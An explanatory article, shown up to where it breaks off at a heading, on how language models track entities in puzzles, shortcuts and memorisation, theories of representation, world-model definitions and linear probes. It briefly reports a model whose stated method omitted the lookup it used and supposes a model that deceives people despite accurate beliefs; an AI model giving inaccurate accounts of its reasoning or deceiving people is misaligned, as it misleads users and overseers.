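# How question-answering systems represent the things they answer about, and how to test whether they do so reliably

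## What a system must keep track of to answer a question

A question-answering system is a computer program that answers questions asked in ordinary language. Programmers built the first ones in the early 1960s by writing out facts and rules by hand. Most of today's are language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People ask these systems about particular things, such as which drawer holds the keys or which street leads to the station. Researchers call these things entities, and they call the entities' properties and relations at a given moment the state. A system that answers correctly may contain an accurate record of the state, or it may have produced the answer in some other way, and it is hard to tell which from the answer alone.

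A puzzle about boxes serves as the usual small example. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, introduced it, and Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, use a version that begins "The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1". The opening goes on to place a clock and a jar in Box 2, and a television, a brain, a book and a pin in Boxes 3 to 6, one object to a box. Three operations follow, and then the text breaks off: "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the". The system has to supply the rest. A reader with a pencil would work it out like this:

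| Step | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1 | nothing | peach, watch, apple | clock |

So the right answer is the peach, the watch and the apple. Kim and Schuster accept the objects in any order, but an answer that leaves out an object or adds one counts as wrong. Their program generated 2,200 scenarios at random, using a list of 100 ordinary nouns. Each scenario has seven boxes, at most three objects per box and twelve operations. They ask about every box before the first operation and again after each one, which makes 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario.

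### What the answer depends on

A system first has to identify the things the text is about. In *Discourse Referents* (1969), the linguist Karttunen described a device that keeps track of the individuals people mention and what they have said about them. It must recognize when a sentence introduces something new. "I have a car" introduces a car that the next sentence can refer to as "it" or "the car", but "I don't have a car" introduces nothing. The device must also recognize when two descriptions refer to the same thing. In an example recipe from Kim and Schuster, "a light batter" and "the final batter" are the same batter, so anything the cook does to one happens to the other.

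The boxes text makes this part easy because each object has the same name throughout. The harder part is binding, or keeping each property attached to the right entity. A system could have a perfect list of the nine objects and seven boxes and still be unable to answer, because it also needs to know which object is in which box.

The operations then change these links. The last one affects two boxes at once and leaves Box 0 empty, although no sentence mentions that. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, give a simpler, everyday example: somebody takes a key out of a box that held only the key, and a reader immediately infers that the box is empty. Their test uses short stories about tidying a room. In one, Sophia puts a key into a basket, notices a photo there, then moves the key to a box and the photo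 to a bag. The question is where the key is. One accurate record of where each object is would be enough to answer this and to work out what a place contains, as the boxes puzzle requires.

Sometimes a reader needs to know the current state just to understand the next operation. Kim and Schuster wrote a variant with a big brain and a small brain, in which operations refer to just "the brain" whenever the box involved holds only one of them. Another variant moves the contents of one box into another without listing them. In that variant, an early mistake leads to later ones, because a reader who is wrong about what a box contains will move the wrong objects out of it.

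### Four ways to reach a right answer

Suppose a system correctly completes the text with the peach, the watch and the apple. It may have represented the state, meaning that some inner condition carried the information that these objects were in Box 1, and the answer depended on that condition. (Philosophers dispute what makes an inner condition a representation.) But a heuristic, memorisation or a guess could have produced the same words.

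A heuristic is a shortcut that gives right answers in common cases without representing the state. The boxes puzzle allows several heuristics, which readers can apply by hand to the running example.

| Rule | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 | Boxes 3 to 6 | Boxes right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Track the state | nothing | peach, watch, apple | clock | all right | 7 of 7 |
| Repeat the opening description | apple | peach | clock, jar | all right | 4 of 7 |
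| Name the last object mentioned with the box | apple | apple | jar | all right | 4 of 7 |
| List every object mentioned in a clause with the box | apple | peach, watch, apple | clock, jar | all right | 5 of 7 |
| List them, but leave out whatever follows "Remove" | apple | peach, watch, apple | clock | all right | 6 of 7 |

The question about Box 1, which ends the example, is a poor test because listing every object that shares a clause with Box 1 answers it perfectly without tracking any moves. If a tester checked only the next word, naming the last object mentioned would also pass, since a correct answer can begin with "apple". The question about Box 5 is an even worse test, because no operation touches that box. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) points out that in all such cases, copying from the opening description is enough. The question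 about Box 0 is the informative one, because all four shortcuts wrongly leave the apple in that box.

The shortcut about "Remove" resembles one that Tang and colleagues found in a real model, CodeLlama-13B. When the text removes an object from a box, the model internally marks the object as removed, regardless of which box it was in, and this makes the object a less likely answer for every box. This causes no errors in the original puzzles, because no two boxes ever hold the same kind of object. But if Box 0 holds a pill and Box 3 holds a jar and another pill, removing the pill from Box 0 leaves the contents of Box 3 unchanged. A system that has ruled out pills for every box will answer that Box 3 holds only the jar.

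Shortcuts can account for most of a respectable score. An earlier experiment by Li, Nye and Andreas tried to read the states of seven beakers of coloured liquid from a model's internal values, and succeeded for about 75% of them. Kim and Schuster found that 62.7% of the states were the same as at the start, so a program that repeated the opening description would get that score. Many of the other beakers ended up empty, which a word like "drain" reveals. The success rate was 86.8% on these easy cases taken together, but only 3.1% on the remaining 12.4% of cases, which require following the changes.

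Heuristics are harder to spot outside the laboratory because they usually give good answers. For example, walking to a nearby place is nearly always sensible. *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of trick questions, includes cases where the place is a car wash, so the person needs to bring the car. Models scored 40% on average on questions with this sort of unstated physical constraint.

Memorisation means answering from stored training text instead of working the answer out. A model that met this puzzle and its solution in training could reproduce the solution without keeping track of the boxes. Kim and Schuster therefore publish their puzzles only in a password-protected file, to try to keep them out of later models' training data. Results on riddles support this precaution. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models averaged 84.9% on genuine riddles and 50.7% on questions that are worded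 like riddles but call for a plain, literal answer. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked for the rest word for word. Models that could complete more riddles also solved more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This fits memorisation but doesn't prove it, because with only nine models, the stronger ones may simply be better at both recall and reasoning.

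How strong a rival guessing is depends on what the guesser chooses from. Somebody who picks three of the text's nine objects at random will name the contents of Box 1 once in 84 tries. The guesser that Kim and Schuster use for comparison does much better, because it draws zero to three objects only from those that have shared a clause with the box. For Box 1, those are exactly the three right objects, so the guess is right a quarter of the time if each number of objects is equally likely. For Box 5, the only such object is the book, so the guess can only be "the book" or "nothing".

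Kim and Schuster gave the boxes puzzle its rather odd contents to guard against these shortcuts. They avoided natural material such as recipes, because a model may have learned from its training text that eggs often end up in a bowl. They left out any operation that empties a box, since a model could then answer from a single word. They also worded the training and test material differently in some experiments, and made sure that no test puzzle repeated the pattern of a training puzzle with different nouns. These measures make shortcuts less effective, but the pill example shows that some still work.

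### Written records and learned ones

Some systems, such as databases, keep a record that people can read directly, so finding out what they track doesn't require a clever test. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, described a program, later known as SHRDLU, that conversed in typed English about a simulated table with a box, some blocks and some pyramids on it. Its entire record of the scene fits on a page. One line classes the object :B4 as a pyramid, another gives its colour as blue, and the line (#CONTAIN :BOX :B4) places it in the box. Whenever an object moves, small routines delete the lines that have become false and add the new ones. In the published conversation, the user has the program put a block in the box and then asks what the box contains. The program prints "THE BLUE PYRAMID AND THE BLUE BLOCK", which a reader can check against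 the two lines that place those objects in the box.

Winograd's program stores some facts and works out others when a question calls for them. It records which object supports which, because it needs that constantly, but calculates "behind" and "to the right of" from the objects' coordinates. An explicit record can still be wrong. The program treats an object as resting on whatever lies directly below its centre of gravity, so it fails to recognise that a simple bridge has any support. The advantage of an explicit record is that an engineer can trace a wrong answer about a bridge to the rule that caused it. Winograd contrasted his program with ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist by rearranging the user's words and reacting to a few key ones. The word "mother" could trigger a request to hear more about the user's family, but ELIZA had no record of any family.

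A language model computes with lists of numbers instead of a page of lines like SHRDLU's. It cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list for every token. These numbers, called activations, change with the input. The weights, a much larger set of numbers that determine how each layer computes, stay fixed after training. Through a mechanism called attention, the computation at one token can use the activations at earlier tokens, so the computation at the final "the" of the puzzle can use information from "watch" or "Box 1" many words before. At the last token, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

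Models that predict the next word can usually attend only to earlier text, so they compute their activations at "Put the watch into Box 1" before they reach the question. A model could update the contents of all seven boxes as it reads, or it could wait until the end and then gather the relevant operations. Either way, any record of where the apple is would be in the activations, in a form that no programmer chose and no one can simply read, whereas a solution memorised in training would come from the weights.

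A model's stage of training affects its test results. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further on examples of requests and good responses, so it answers when asked a question. Drożdż and Heilbron tested both kinds from the OLMo 2 family in two ways. They asked directly where the object was, and they compared the probabilities that the model gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation of the story. Tuning raised scores on the direct question by up to 52.4 percentage points but did not improve scores on the comparison, where the smallest model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. A base model that fails to answer a question may therefore have the information but not have learned to answer questions.

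Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If a model lists the contents of every box after each operation, people can read that list, much as SHRDLU's designer could read the program's own record. However, the model's answer may not have come from those written steps.

### Right, right for the right reason, and right next time

Disputes about whether a model "really" keeps track of the boxes often treat three questions as one: whether its answer is right, whether it is right for the right reason, and whether the system will be right next time. One can answer the first by comparing the answer with the true state. The second depends on the process that produced the answer, and the third depends on how well that process works on other questions, or on the same question asked again.

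A system can answer reliably for the wrong reason. Striking out a removed object everywhere is the wrong method, but it never causes an error in a collection of puzzles where no object occurs twice. A high score on those puzzles would be repeatable but would be no evidence of how the system handles the pill. SHRDLU had the opposite problem. It answered from an explicit record, but in a 1991 interview its author recalled having worked through the famous conversation line by line, and said that a question outside it had only some probability of getting an answer. The software running a language model may also pick the next token partly at random, so the same puzzle can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on another.

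A system's explanation of how it got its answer can be inaccurate, even when the answer is correct and the method it describes would work. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. Part of the computation was ordinary addition. Another part worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the researchers asked for the method, the model's explanation described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, but left out the lookup.

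More right answers of the same kind don't show which process produced them either. Drożdż and Heilbron found that even quite small models track stories well, but they note that outputs alone cannot identify the algorithm behind them. Identifying it requires examining the activations or finding a puzzle, like the one with two pills, on which the rival processes give different answers.

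## When an inner state counts as a representation

A language model computes so many activations that some will vary with almost any property of its input. Machine-learning researchers often call any such activation a representation, and in that loose sense every model represents the boxes, even one that gets every question wrong. Philosophers and cognitive scientists want the word to help explain why a system behaves as it does, so they add conditions. Depending on the account, a state may have to carry information about a thing, share that thing's structure, affect what the system does, or be capable of being wrong.

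### Carrying information

A state carries information about a feature of the world if knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information. For a state R and a feature z, it is

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

Here H(R) is the average surprise at learning the value of R, and H(R | z) is the surprise that remains once z is known. Suppose the apple is equally likely to be in Box 0 or Box 1, and one activation is high when the apple is in Box 1 and low otherwise. That activation carries one bit, which is all the information there is about the apple's location. If it matches the location only nine times in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits. Any amount above zero satisfies the condition.

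Tree rings carry information about how old a tree is and which years were dry, but few people would say that the tree represents its age. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, make the same point about green leaves, which carry information about past sunlight. They add that if carrying information were enough, causes would represent their effects just as effects represent their causes, which would mean that a drought represents the narrow ring it produces.

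Information is also always true, while a representation may be false, and *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses this difference to distinguish them. For example, some trees grow two rings in one year when a drought interrupts the growing season. A forester who counts both gets the wrong age, but the mistake is in the forester's count, not in the rings. Baker and colleagues give the example of glasses with prisms that flip the image entering the eye. Someone who has just put them on reaches to the left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is, even though the flipped image carries as much information as the normal one.

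### Sharing structure

On a map of Toronto, places that are near each other in the city are also close together, so a visitor can work out a route that nobody has described. Structural theories hold that a representation must mirror the relations among the things it represents, as the map does, and not merely correlate with them. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet this condition, partly because of an experiment on colour by Patel and Pavlick.

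Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 sixty examples that paired a colour's name with its RGB code, the three numbers that specify it on a screen. The examples all came from one part of the spectrum, and the model had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. The researchers then rotated the whole colour space, which gave the codes new names but preserved the relations between the colours, so remembered colour charts would not help. The model scored 36% after the rotation, but 13% when the researchers shuffled the names at random. This is good evidence that the model used relations between colours, although it comes only from the model's answers.

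Requiring a state to share the structure of what it represents doesn't exclude tree rings, since their order matches the order of the years. It also doesn't settle what a state represents. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that several sets of things can stand in the same relations. An inner arrangement that fits seven boxes, for example, would fit seven drawers just as well. Some representations also seem to need little structure, such as a low-oil warning light, which has only two states. Structure matters mainly because it explains how a system can answer new questions.

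### Being used

Yetman uses the example of a map to show that a system has to use a state for the information it carries. A map carries information about the ink that the printer had in stock, and its owner can use it to soak up spilled milk, but neither fact alone makes it a representation. He says that a state represents a feature if it meets four conditions: it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. He leaves open whether a state could represent something without meeting all four conditions.

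A system can contain information in a form it can't readily use. Baker and colleagues point out that the signals leaving the retina contain the information needed to identify an object, but the brain has to process them much further before the identity is easy to read off. In neural networks, researchers usually count information as usable if a linear function can extract it, which means multiplying each activation by a fixed weight and adding up the results. That is an assumption about what the rest of the network can do. Even information in a convenient form may have no effect. Many parts of a monkey's nervous system may carry information about which way a field of dots is moving, but neuroscientists single out one area, MT, because altering its activity changes the monkey's judgement.

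A thermostat meets this condition better than a tree does. Older models contain a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, and at a set temperature the bend switches the heating off. The strip carries information about the room's temperature, and the thermostat uses the strip for that information. It can also go wrong, because a lamp placed beside it will keep the heating off in a cold room.

Some philosophers would still exclude the thermostat, because it is in constant contact with the air it responds to. Yetman contrasts such feedback loops with inner proxies that stand in for something. Baker and colleagues describe abilities that seem to need such proxies because they deal with things that are distant, abstract or non-existent. Answering that Box 0 is empty is closer to these abilities, since no sentence in the puzzle mentions that it is empty. Whether the thermostat counts matters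 little, because any representation it has would be of one quantity, and the thermostat could do only one thing with it.

### Being able to be wrong

The strip beside the lamp correctly indicates its own temperature, so it is wrong only if its job is to indicate the temperature of the room. Baker and colleagues raise the same problem with a brain area that responds to faces and, let us suppose, responds identically to electrical outlets that look like faces. Its activity could accurately represent "a face or something like one". It misrepresents an outlet only if we assume that the area's task is to find people.

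The removal mark in CodeLlama-13B is an example of this. It is accurate as a record that a pill has left some box, but the model also uses it when answering about Box 3, which still holds a pill. Given that use, it is reasonable to say the model misrepresents Box 3.

Nobody decided what each activation in a language model is for, the way a maker decides what a thermostat is for. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that training gives activations their functions, much as natural selection gave functions to certain visual states in toads. Selection kept those states because toads that had them caught more flies, and training keeps the weights that improve predictions. Mutations are random and training adjustments are not, but they argue that this difference is irrelevant because both processes establish what counts as working properly.

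The philosopher Harding proposed that a language model's inner state represents something if the state carries information about it, the model uses that information, and the state can misrepresent it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies these criteria to a small network that judges whether items are the same. In one case, part of the network treats two different items as the same, which helps explain why the network outputs the wrong label.

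Yetman drops the criterion that a representation must be able to misrepresent. He imagines a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else, which still works for a driver who stays on the highways. Conversely, a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost. These cases show that an accurate representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. They don't show that something could be a representation without being able to misrepresent, because the first map contains many errors and the second could contain some.

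### The definition of a world model

Researchers use "world model" for a representation of the state of a whole domain, such as all seven boxes. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, wanted a definition that experimenters could check. They look at what happens inside a network, whereas other researchers define a world model purely by behaviour.

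Their definition divides a network's computation into two stages, with an inner state Z between them. The table below applies their scheme to the boxes puzzle and to their own worked example, a 2017 network that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found that a single neuron in it indicated whether a review was positive or negative as accurately as the best systems of the time.

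| Symbol | Meaning | Boxes puzzle | Sentiment neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W | the world | the boxes, the objects and the moves | the reviewers and their feelings |
| α | observation, from W to X | the program that writes the text | writing and collecting reviews |
| X | input | the text of the puzzle | the text of the review |
| f₁ | first stage, from X to Z | the layers up to a chosen point | the intermediate calculations |
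| Z | inner state | the activations at that point | the activations of the neurons |
| f₂ | second stage, from Z to Y | the remaining layers | the final calculations |
| Y | output | probabilities for the next word | the next character |
| M | world model | a list of what each box contains | the writer's sentiment |
| φ₁ | modelling function, from W to M | noting where each object ended up | a person labelling the sentiment |
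| g | simple map, from Z to M | a weighted sum of activations | picking out one neuron |

The inner state Z contains the world model M if

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

where the functions on the right apply in order from right to left. In other words, two routes from the world to M must give the same result. One route is to look at the boxes and write down their contents. The other is to describe the boxes and the moves in text, run the network as far as Z, and read the contents off the activations with g.

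Both φ₁ and g must be simple, and the experimenter has to decide in advance what counts as simple. Otherwise the definition would be empty, because an experimenter could choose any g, call its output M, and declare that the network contains a model of M. Also, if the activations merely preserved the wording of the puzzle, a complicated enough g could follow all the moves itself, and the experimenter would learn nothing from its success about how the network answers. For φ₁, simplicity often just means that a person can understand and apply the function, as with labelling a review.

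Real networks are rarely exact, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation. They think even a map that does clearly better than chance can be reasonable to accept, though they acknowledge that such a network may combine a world model with heuristics. The beakers experiment is a reason for caution, because the success rate was far above chance overall but close to zero on the cases that required following the changes.

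The definition also requires relatively little, since it covers the current state of the world but not the ability to predict how an action would change it.

### Learned, emergent, causal and local

Some networks would meet the definition for uninteresting reasons. Li and colleagues add four terms to mark these cases.

A world model is learned if no equally simple function could have extracted it from the input directly. This rules out cases in which the data already contained the model. For example, simple linear functions of word co-occurrence counts, which measure how often words appear near each other, roughly capture relations such as that between a country and its capital. Gurnee and Tegmark found that a linear function could recover the locations of places from activations in Llama-2. Goldstein and Levinstein take the clear geographical pattern as a sign that Llama-2 has gone beyond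 statistical associations. Li and colleagues say that this would need more work to establish. Their caution seems right, because co-occurrence counts might also produce a tidy map.

Takens's theorem gives a less obvious example. It applies to systems whose state at each moment determines the next, when an observer records only one number at a time. Under mild conditions, if n numbers describe the full state, 2n + 1 successive observations are enough to reconstruct it. A pendulum's state is its angle and speed, so n is 2. One reading of the angle doesn't reveal the speed, but five successive readings determine both. A network that predicts the next reading may therefore contain the pendulum's full state just because it keeps the last few readings.

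The sentiment neuron passes this test if "simple" means looking at one coordinate, because you can't tell from any single character of a review whether the writer was pleased. The case is weaker if weighted sums also count as simple, because a tally of words like "great" and "refund" would sort many reviews correctly without a neural network.

A world model is emergent if no simple function could extract it from the output. This rules out tasks whose answer already contains the state. If engineers train a network to label the sentiment of reviews, it must have information about sentiment somewhere before the final step, so finding it there is no surprise. Similarly, a network trained to list the contents of every box after every move would have to compute that list. The sentiment neuron passes, because the next character of a review seldom shows the writer's mood. (Other researchers use "emergent"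 for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a different matter.)

A world model is causal if the output depends on it. Li and colleagues describe a network whose inner state has two parts. One part contains a perfect world model, while the later layers use only the other. Researchers could recover the state of the world from such a network, but that would not help them explain its answers. In the ideal case, M determines the entire output, so some function φ₂ satisfies φ₂ ∘ g = f₂. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find such a complete world model inside ChatGPT, so they allow a weaker version in which M determines only some aspect A of the output. The requirement then becomes h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g, where h extracts A from the output, and A must vary from case to case.

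For the sentiment neuron, A is the sentiment of the network's text, and h is a human judgement of that sentiment. When Radford and colleagues held the neuron at zero, the network generated negative text, and when they held it at one, the text was positive. The neuron is therefore a causal but very incomplete world model, since it doesn't determine the next character. A later study questioned the neuron's role in prediction, though Li and colleagues consider those results unclear.

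A world model is local if it works for only part of the world. The language model in the beakers experiment had been tuned on descriptions of a narrow domain, and there was no evidence that the state found inside it helped explain how it handled other text. Calling a world model local makes clear that success in one domain is not evidence about all of them. Li and colleagues suspect that local world models are the most researchers can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

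### A machine that only stores answers

Li and colleagues define a world model by inner states because they don't believe that perfect answers prove one exists. The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic argument for this kind of view in 1981. As Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, recount it, Block imagined a huge team of people who spend years writing a good answer to everything that a judge might say to a machine. The machine only looks the answers up. Block was concerned with intelligence, but the argument also applies to representation:

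1. A conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many ways.
2. For each of them, people could write down a sensible reply in advance.
3. A machine that finds the stored reply and prints it would behave just like a competent speaker.
4. Finding a stored reply doesn't require representing what the conversation is about.
5. So perfect behaviour is possible without representation, and behaviour alone can never prove it.

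Tic-tac-toe makes the first three steps easy to accept. A game lasts at most nine moves, so there are fewer than a million possible move sequences, and a program could store the resulting board for each. Li and colleagues consider it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

The fourth step is more open to dispute. The row that the program finds depends on the moves, so it carries information about the board. The program uses the row to answer, and a misprint in it would look like a mistake about the board. The row therefore has some claim to be a representation by the criteria of information, use and possible error. But the row number only encodes the list of moves. To get from row numbers to boards, an experimenter would need a second table with an entry for every row, which is not a simple map. The table also has separate rows for different orders of moves that lead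 to the same board, with nothing to connect them. To deny that the table represents the board, one therefore needs a further condition about simplicity or structure.

The usual reply to this argument is that people can ask an unlimited number of questions, and no finite table covers them all. Yetman's example is a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and therefore can't supply 13 × 12. In the boxes puzzle, 100 nouns and just one object in each of seven boxes give about 80 trillion possible opening descriptions, before anyone moves anything.

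Yetman also cites an experiment with the board game Othello, in which a move can flip discs placed earlier. Li and five colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Its predicted moves were legal 99.99% of the time. They then retrained it without any games from a quarter of the game tree and tested it on the full range of games. Its predictions were still legal 99.98% of the time, which a table of stored games could not have achieved.

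This reply works against the claim that a particular system is a plain table, but it doesn't refute Block's conclusion, because a system can succeed in other ways without representing anything. Yetman describes a driver, Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never driven. If she succeeds, she may have a map in her head, but she may also have tried every road or kept turning right in a town where that happens to work. Failure wouldn't prove that she lacks a map either, since she could have a good one and meet a closed road.

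Actual tests are also finite. The boxes test contains 200,200 questions, and a table of the answers would fit on a memory stick. Neural networks can store answers on this scale. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned the labels of millions of items, even though the labels were random and there was no rule to find. They recommend treating Block's machine as the null hypothesis, the default explanation that evidence has to rule out.

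A harder case is a more flexible table, which retrieves the answer stored for the most similar input. In Yetman's example, a translator that compares pairs of letters has never seen "kitty", but matches it to "kitten" and correctly returns *chaton*. Yetman rightly replies that such a system represents features of its input, but those features are spellings. The translator would also return *chaton* for "mitten", which shares even more pairs of letters with "kitten" than "kitty" does.

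### Whether language models meet the conditions

Yetman concludes that representations drive the behaviour of language models at least some of the time. He doesn't say whether these are representations of the world or only of features of text. He also accepts that what counts as robust depends on the task. For example, CodeLlama's removal mark supports robust behaviour on the original puzzles but not on the puzzle with two pills. So whether a model represents the contents of the boxes can depend on which puzzles we are asking about.

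Goldstein and Levinstein make a broader case, arguing that language models satisfy five conditions taken from different theories. The conditions are that a model's activations carry information, that editing those activations changes the output, that the model reasons in familiar patterns, that its inner states mirror relations in the world, and that training selected those states for a purpose. The evidence comes from different systems, which weakens the case. Much of the evidence for the first two conditions comes from the network that plays Othello, the evidence about colour comes from GPT-3, and some of the evidence about reasoning comes from a small network that does modular addition. Nobody has shown that one inner state of one general-purpose language model meets all five conditions.

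Goldstein and Levinstein's replies to sceptics are stronger. Sceptics commonly object that a language model can't represent the world because its training only rewards predicting the next word. They answer that representing the world may be a good way to predict words, just as evolution selected for reproduction and still produced animals that keep track of their surroundings. To the objection that text-only models have never encountered a cat, they reply that cats caused the text about cats, so the models are causally connected to cats, though indirectly. They also discuss the suggestion that models only memorise. The modular addition network did memorise at first, answering all its training examples correctly but doing badly on new ones. With more training, it developed a general method and then discarded what it had memorised.

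In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) address the narrower question of when a model can be said to have something like beliefs. They look for an inner state that marks sentences as true or false and propose four standards for it. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and they argue that meeting only one is not enough.

Accuracy means the marks are mostly right on matters where the model should have the correct information. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a network's activations, to tell true sentences from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein later tested such probes on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that coincided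 with truth in the original sentences.

Herrmann and Levinstein use "coherence" to mean that the marks fit together logically and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. We can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as true. But coherence alone can't show that the marks track truth, because other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, are coherent too.

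Uniformity means that the same method of reading a model's inner states works for every subject, from cities to numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit some evidence against this in current models. They also call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, since a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that researchers find hard to read.

Use means that the model relies on its internal marks of truth and falsity when it produces text. If researchers edit the activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, and the model then recommends going out in the rain with a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is evidence of use. Use is difficult to test in general because a belief's effect on the text depends on the model's other internal states. For example, a model that deceives people relies on accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does, but its text may contradict them.

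These standards don't transfer directly to the boxes. A record that the apple is in Box 1 doesn't have to be a sentence marked as true, and Yetman suggests treating beliefs as one special kind of representation. The result with negated sentences is still relevant because it shows how easily researchers can find a state that matches the one they were looking for on their own test material but not elsewhere.

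### Whether inner states are the right place to look

Inferentialists think this search starts from a mistaken view of meaning. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that words get their meaning from the inferences people draw with them. To understand "apple" is to know, among other things, that an apple is a fruit. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that this theory suits language models well, because they pick up such inferences from the way people use words, without anyone programming logical rules into them. On this view, a model can produce meaningful text without any internal representation of the world. Arai and Tsugawa admit a tension, because Brandom's theory is about the norms speakers hold each other to, whereas a language model manipulates numbers.

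*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) builds its main argument on that tension. In Brandom's account, to assert something is to take on a commitment that other people can challenge. Fenoglio argues that a language model takes on no commitments, since people decide whether its output is correct and answer for the consequences. Fenoglio also draws on Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule, which Saul Kripke developed. A machine's outputs may match the rule of addition so far, but no fact about the machine in isolation determines what it would be correct to say next, because only a shared practice can do that. On this view, no score and no discovery about activations could show that a model means what it says.

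The inferentialists have a point that a state can be wrong only by some standard. When CodeLlama-13B is wrong about the pill in Box 3, that standard comes from the people who wrote the puzzle, not from the model's activations, unless Goldstein and Levinstein are right that training can supply it.

But the objection concerns meaning and responsibility, and has little bearing on the question about the boxes. An inferentialist can say that the correct answer about Box 1 is the one the text entitles a reader to give. A system still has to arrive at that answer, either by tracking what follows from each move or by a shortcut that fails when there are two pills. Researchers can investigate which method the system uses without settling whether it means anything by "apple".

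## What probes and interventions can show

To find out whether a language model keeps a record of the boxes, researchers need to read its activations and then test whether what they read affects its answers. They read the activations with a probe, a small classifier that they train separately from the model. In an intervention, they change the activations and check whether the model's answers change as predicted.

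### How a linear probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model registers that a box is empty. They would go through four steps:

1. Run the model on many puzzles and save its activations at one layer and one token, such as the last word of each text. The model's weights stay fixed.
2. Label each saved list of activations with the truth: 1 if the box is empty, 0 if it isn't.
3. Train the probe on most of the labelled lists.
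4. Test the probe on the rest, which it has never seen.

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and b, and converts the total into a probability. If h is (2, −1), w is (1.5, 0.5) and b is −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe gives the box an 82% chance of being empty. Training adjusts only w and b. For a property with more than two values, the probe computes one total for each value and converts these totals into probabilities that add up to 1.

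The fourth step is a weak test if the held-out cases closely resemble the training cases, because a probe can then pass by relying on some quirk of the wording. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) guards against this when testing probes that separate true statements from false ones. It trains the probes on three subject areas and tests them on a fourth, then repeats this until each area has served as the test.

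### A useless probe with 95% accuracy

Imagine 1,000 held-out cases, in which 50 boxes are empty and 950 aren't. A probe with every weight in w set to zero and b set to −2.94 ignores the activations and gives every box a 5% chance of being empty. It therefore always answers "not empty", and it is right 95% of the time. Another probe that really does use the activations can have exactly the same accuracy:

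| Probe | Empty boxes it finds | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the activations | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95% | 0 |
| Uses the activations | 40 of 50 | 40 of 950 | 95% | 0.62 |

The F1 score in the last column is (2 × hits) / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). For the second probe, that is 80 / (80 + 40 + 10). F1 doesn't count correct "not empty" answers, so a probe that always gave this more common answer would score 0.

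### From readable to represented

Some studies treat a high enough score as sufficient. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which probes language models as they add numbers, takes accuracy at or near 100% on held-out cases to mean that the model has formed a clear and stable representation at that layer. Spelled out, the reasoning is something like this:

1. A simple probe predicts the property from the activations in new cases.
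2. So the activations carry information about the property in a simple form.
3. A simple probe couldn't have worked the property out, so the network must have done so.
4. A network that has worked something out uses it.
5. So the network represents the property.

The second step follows from the first if the score is better than chance. The third may not follow, because the probe may have computed the answer itself or the input may already have contained it. The fourth step is an assumption.

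### Testing whether the probe did the work

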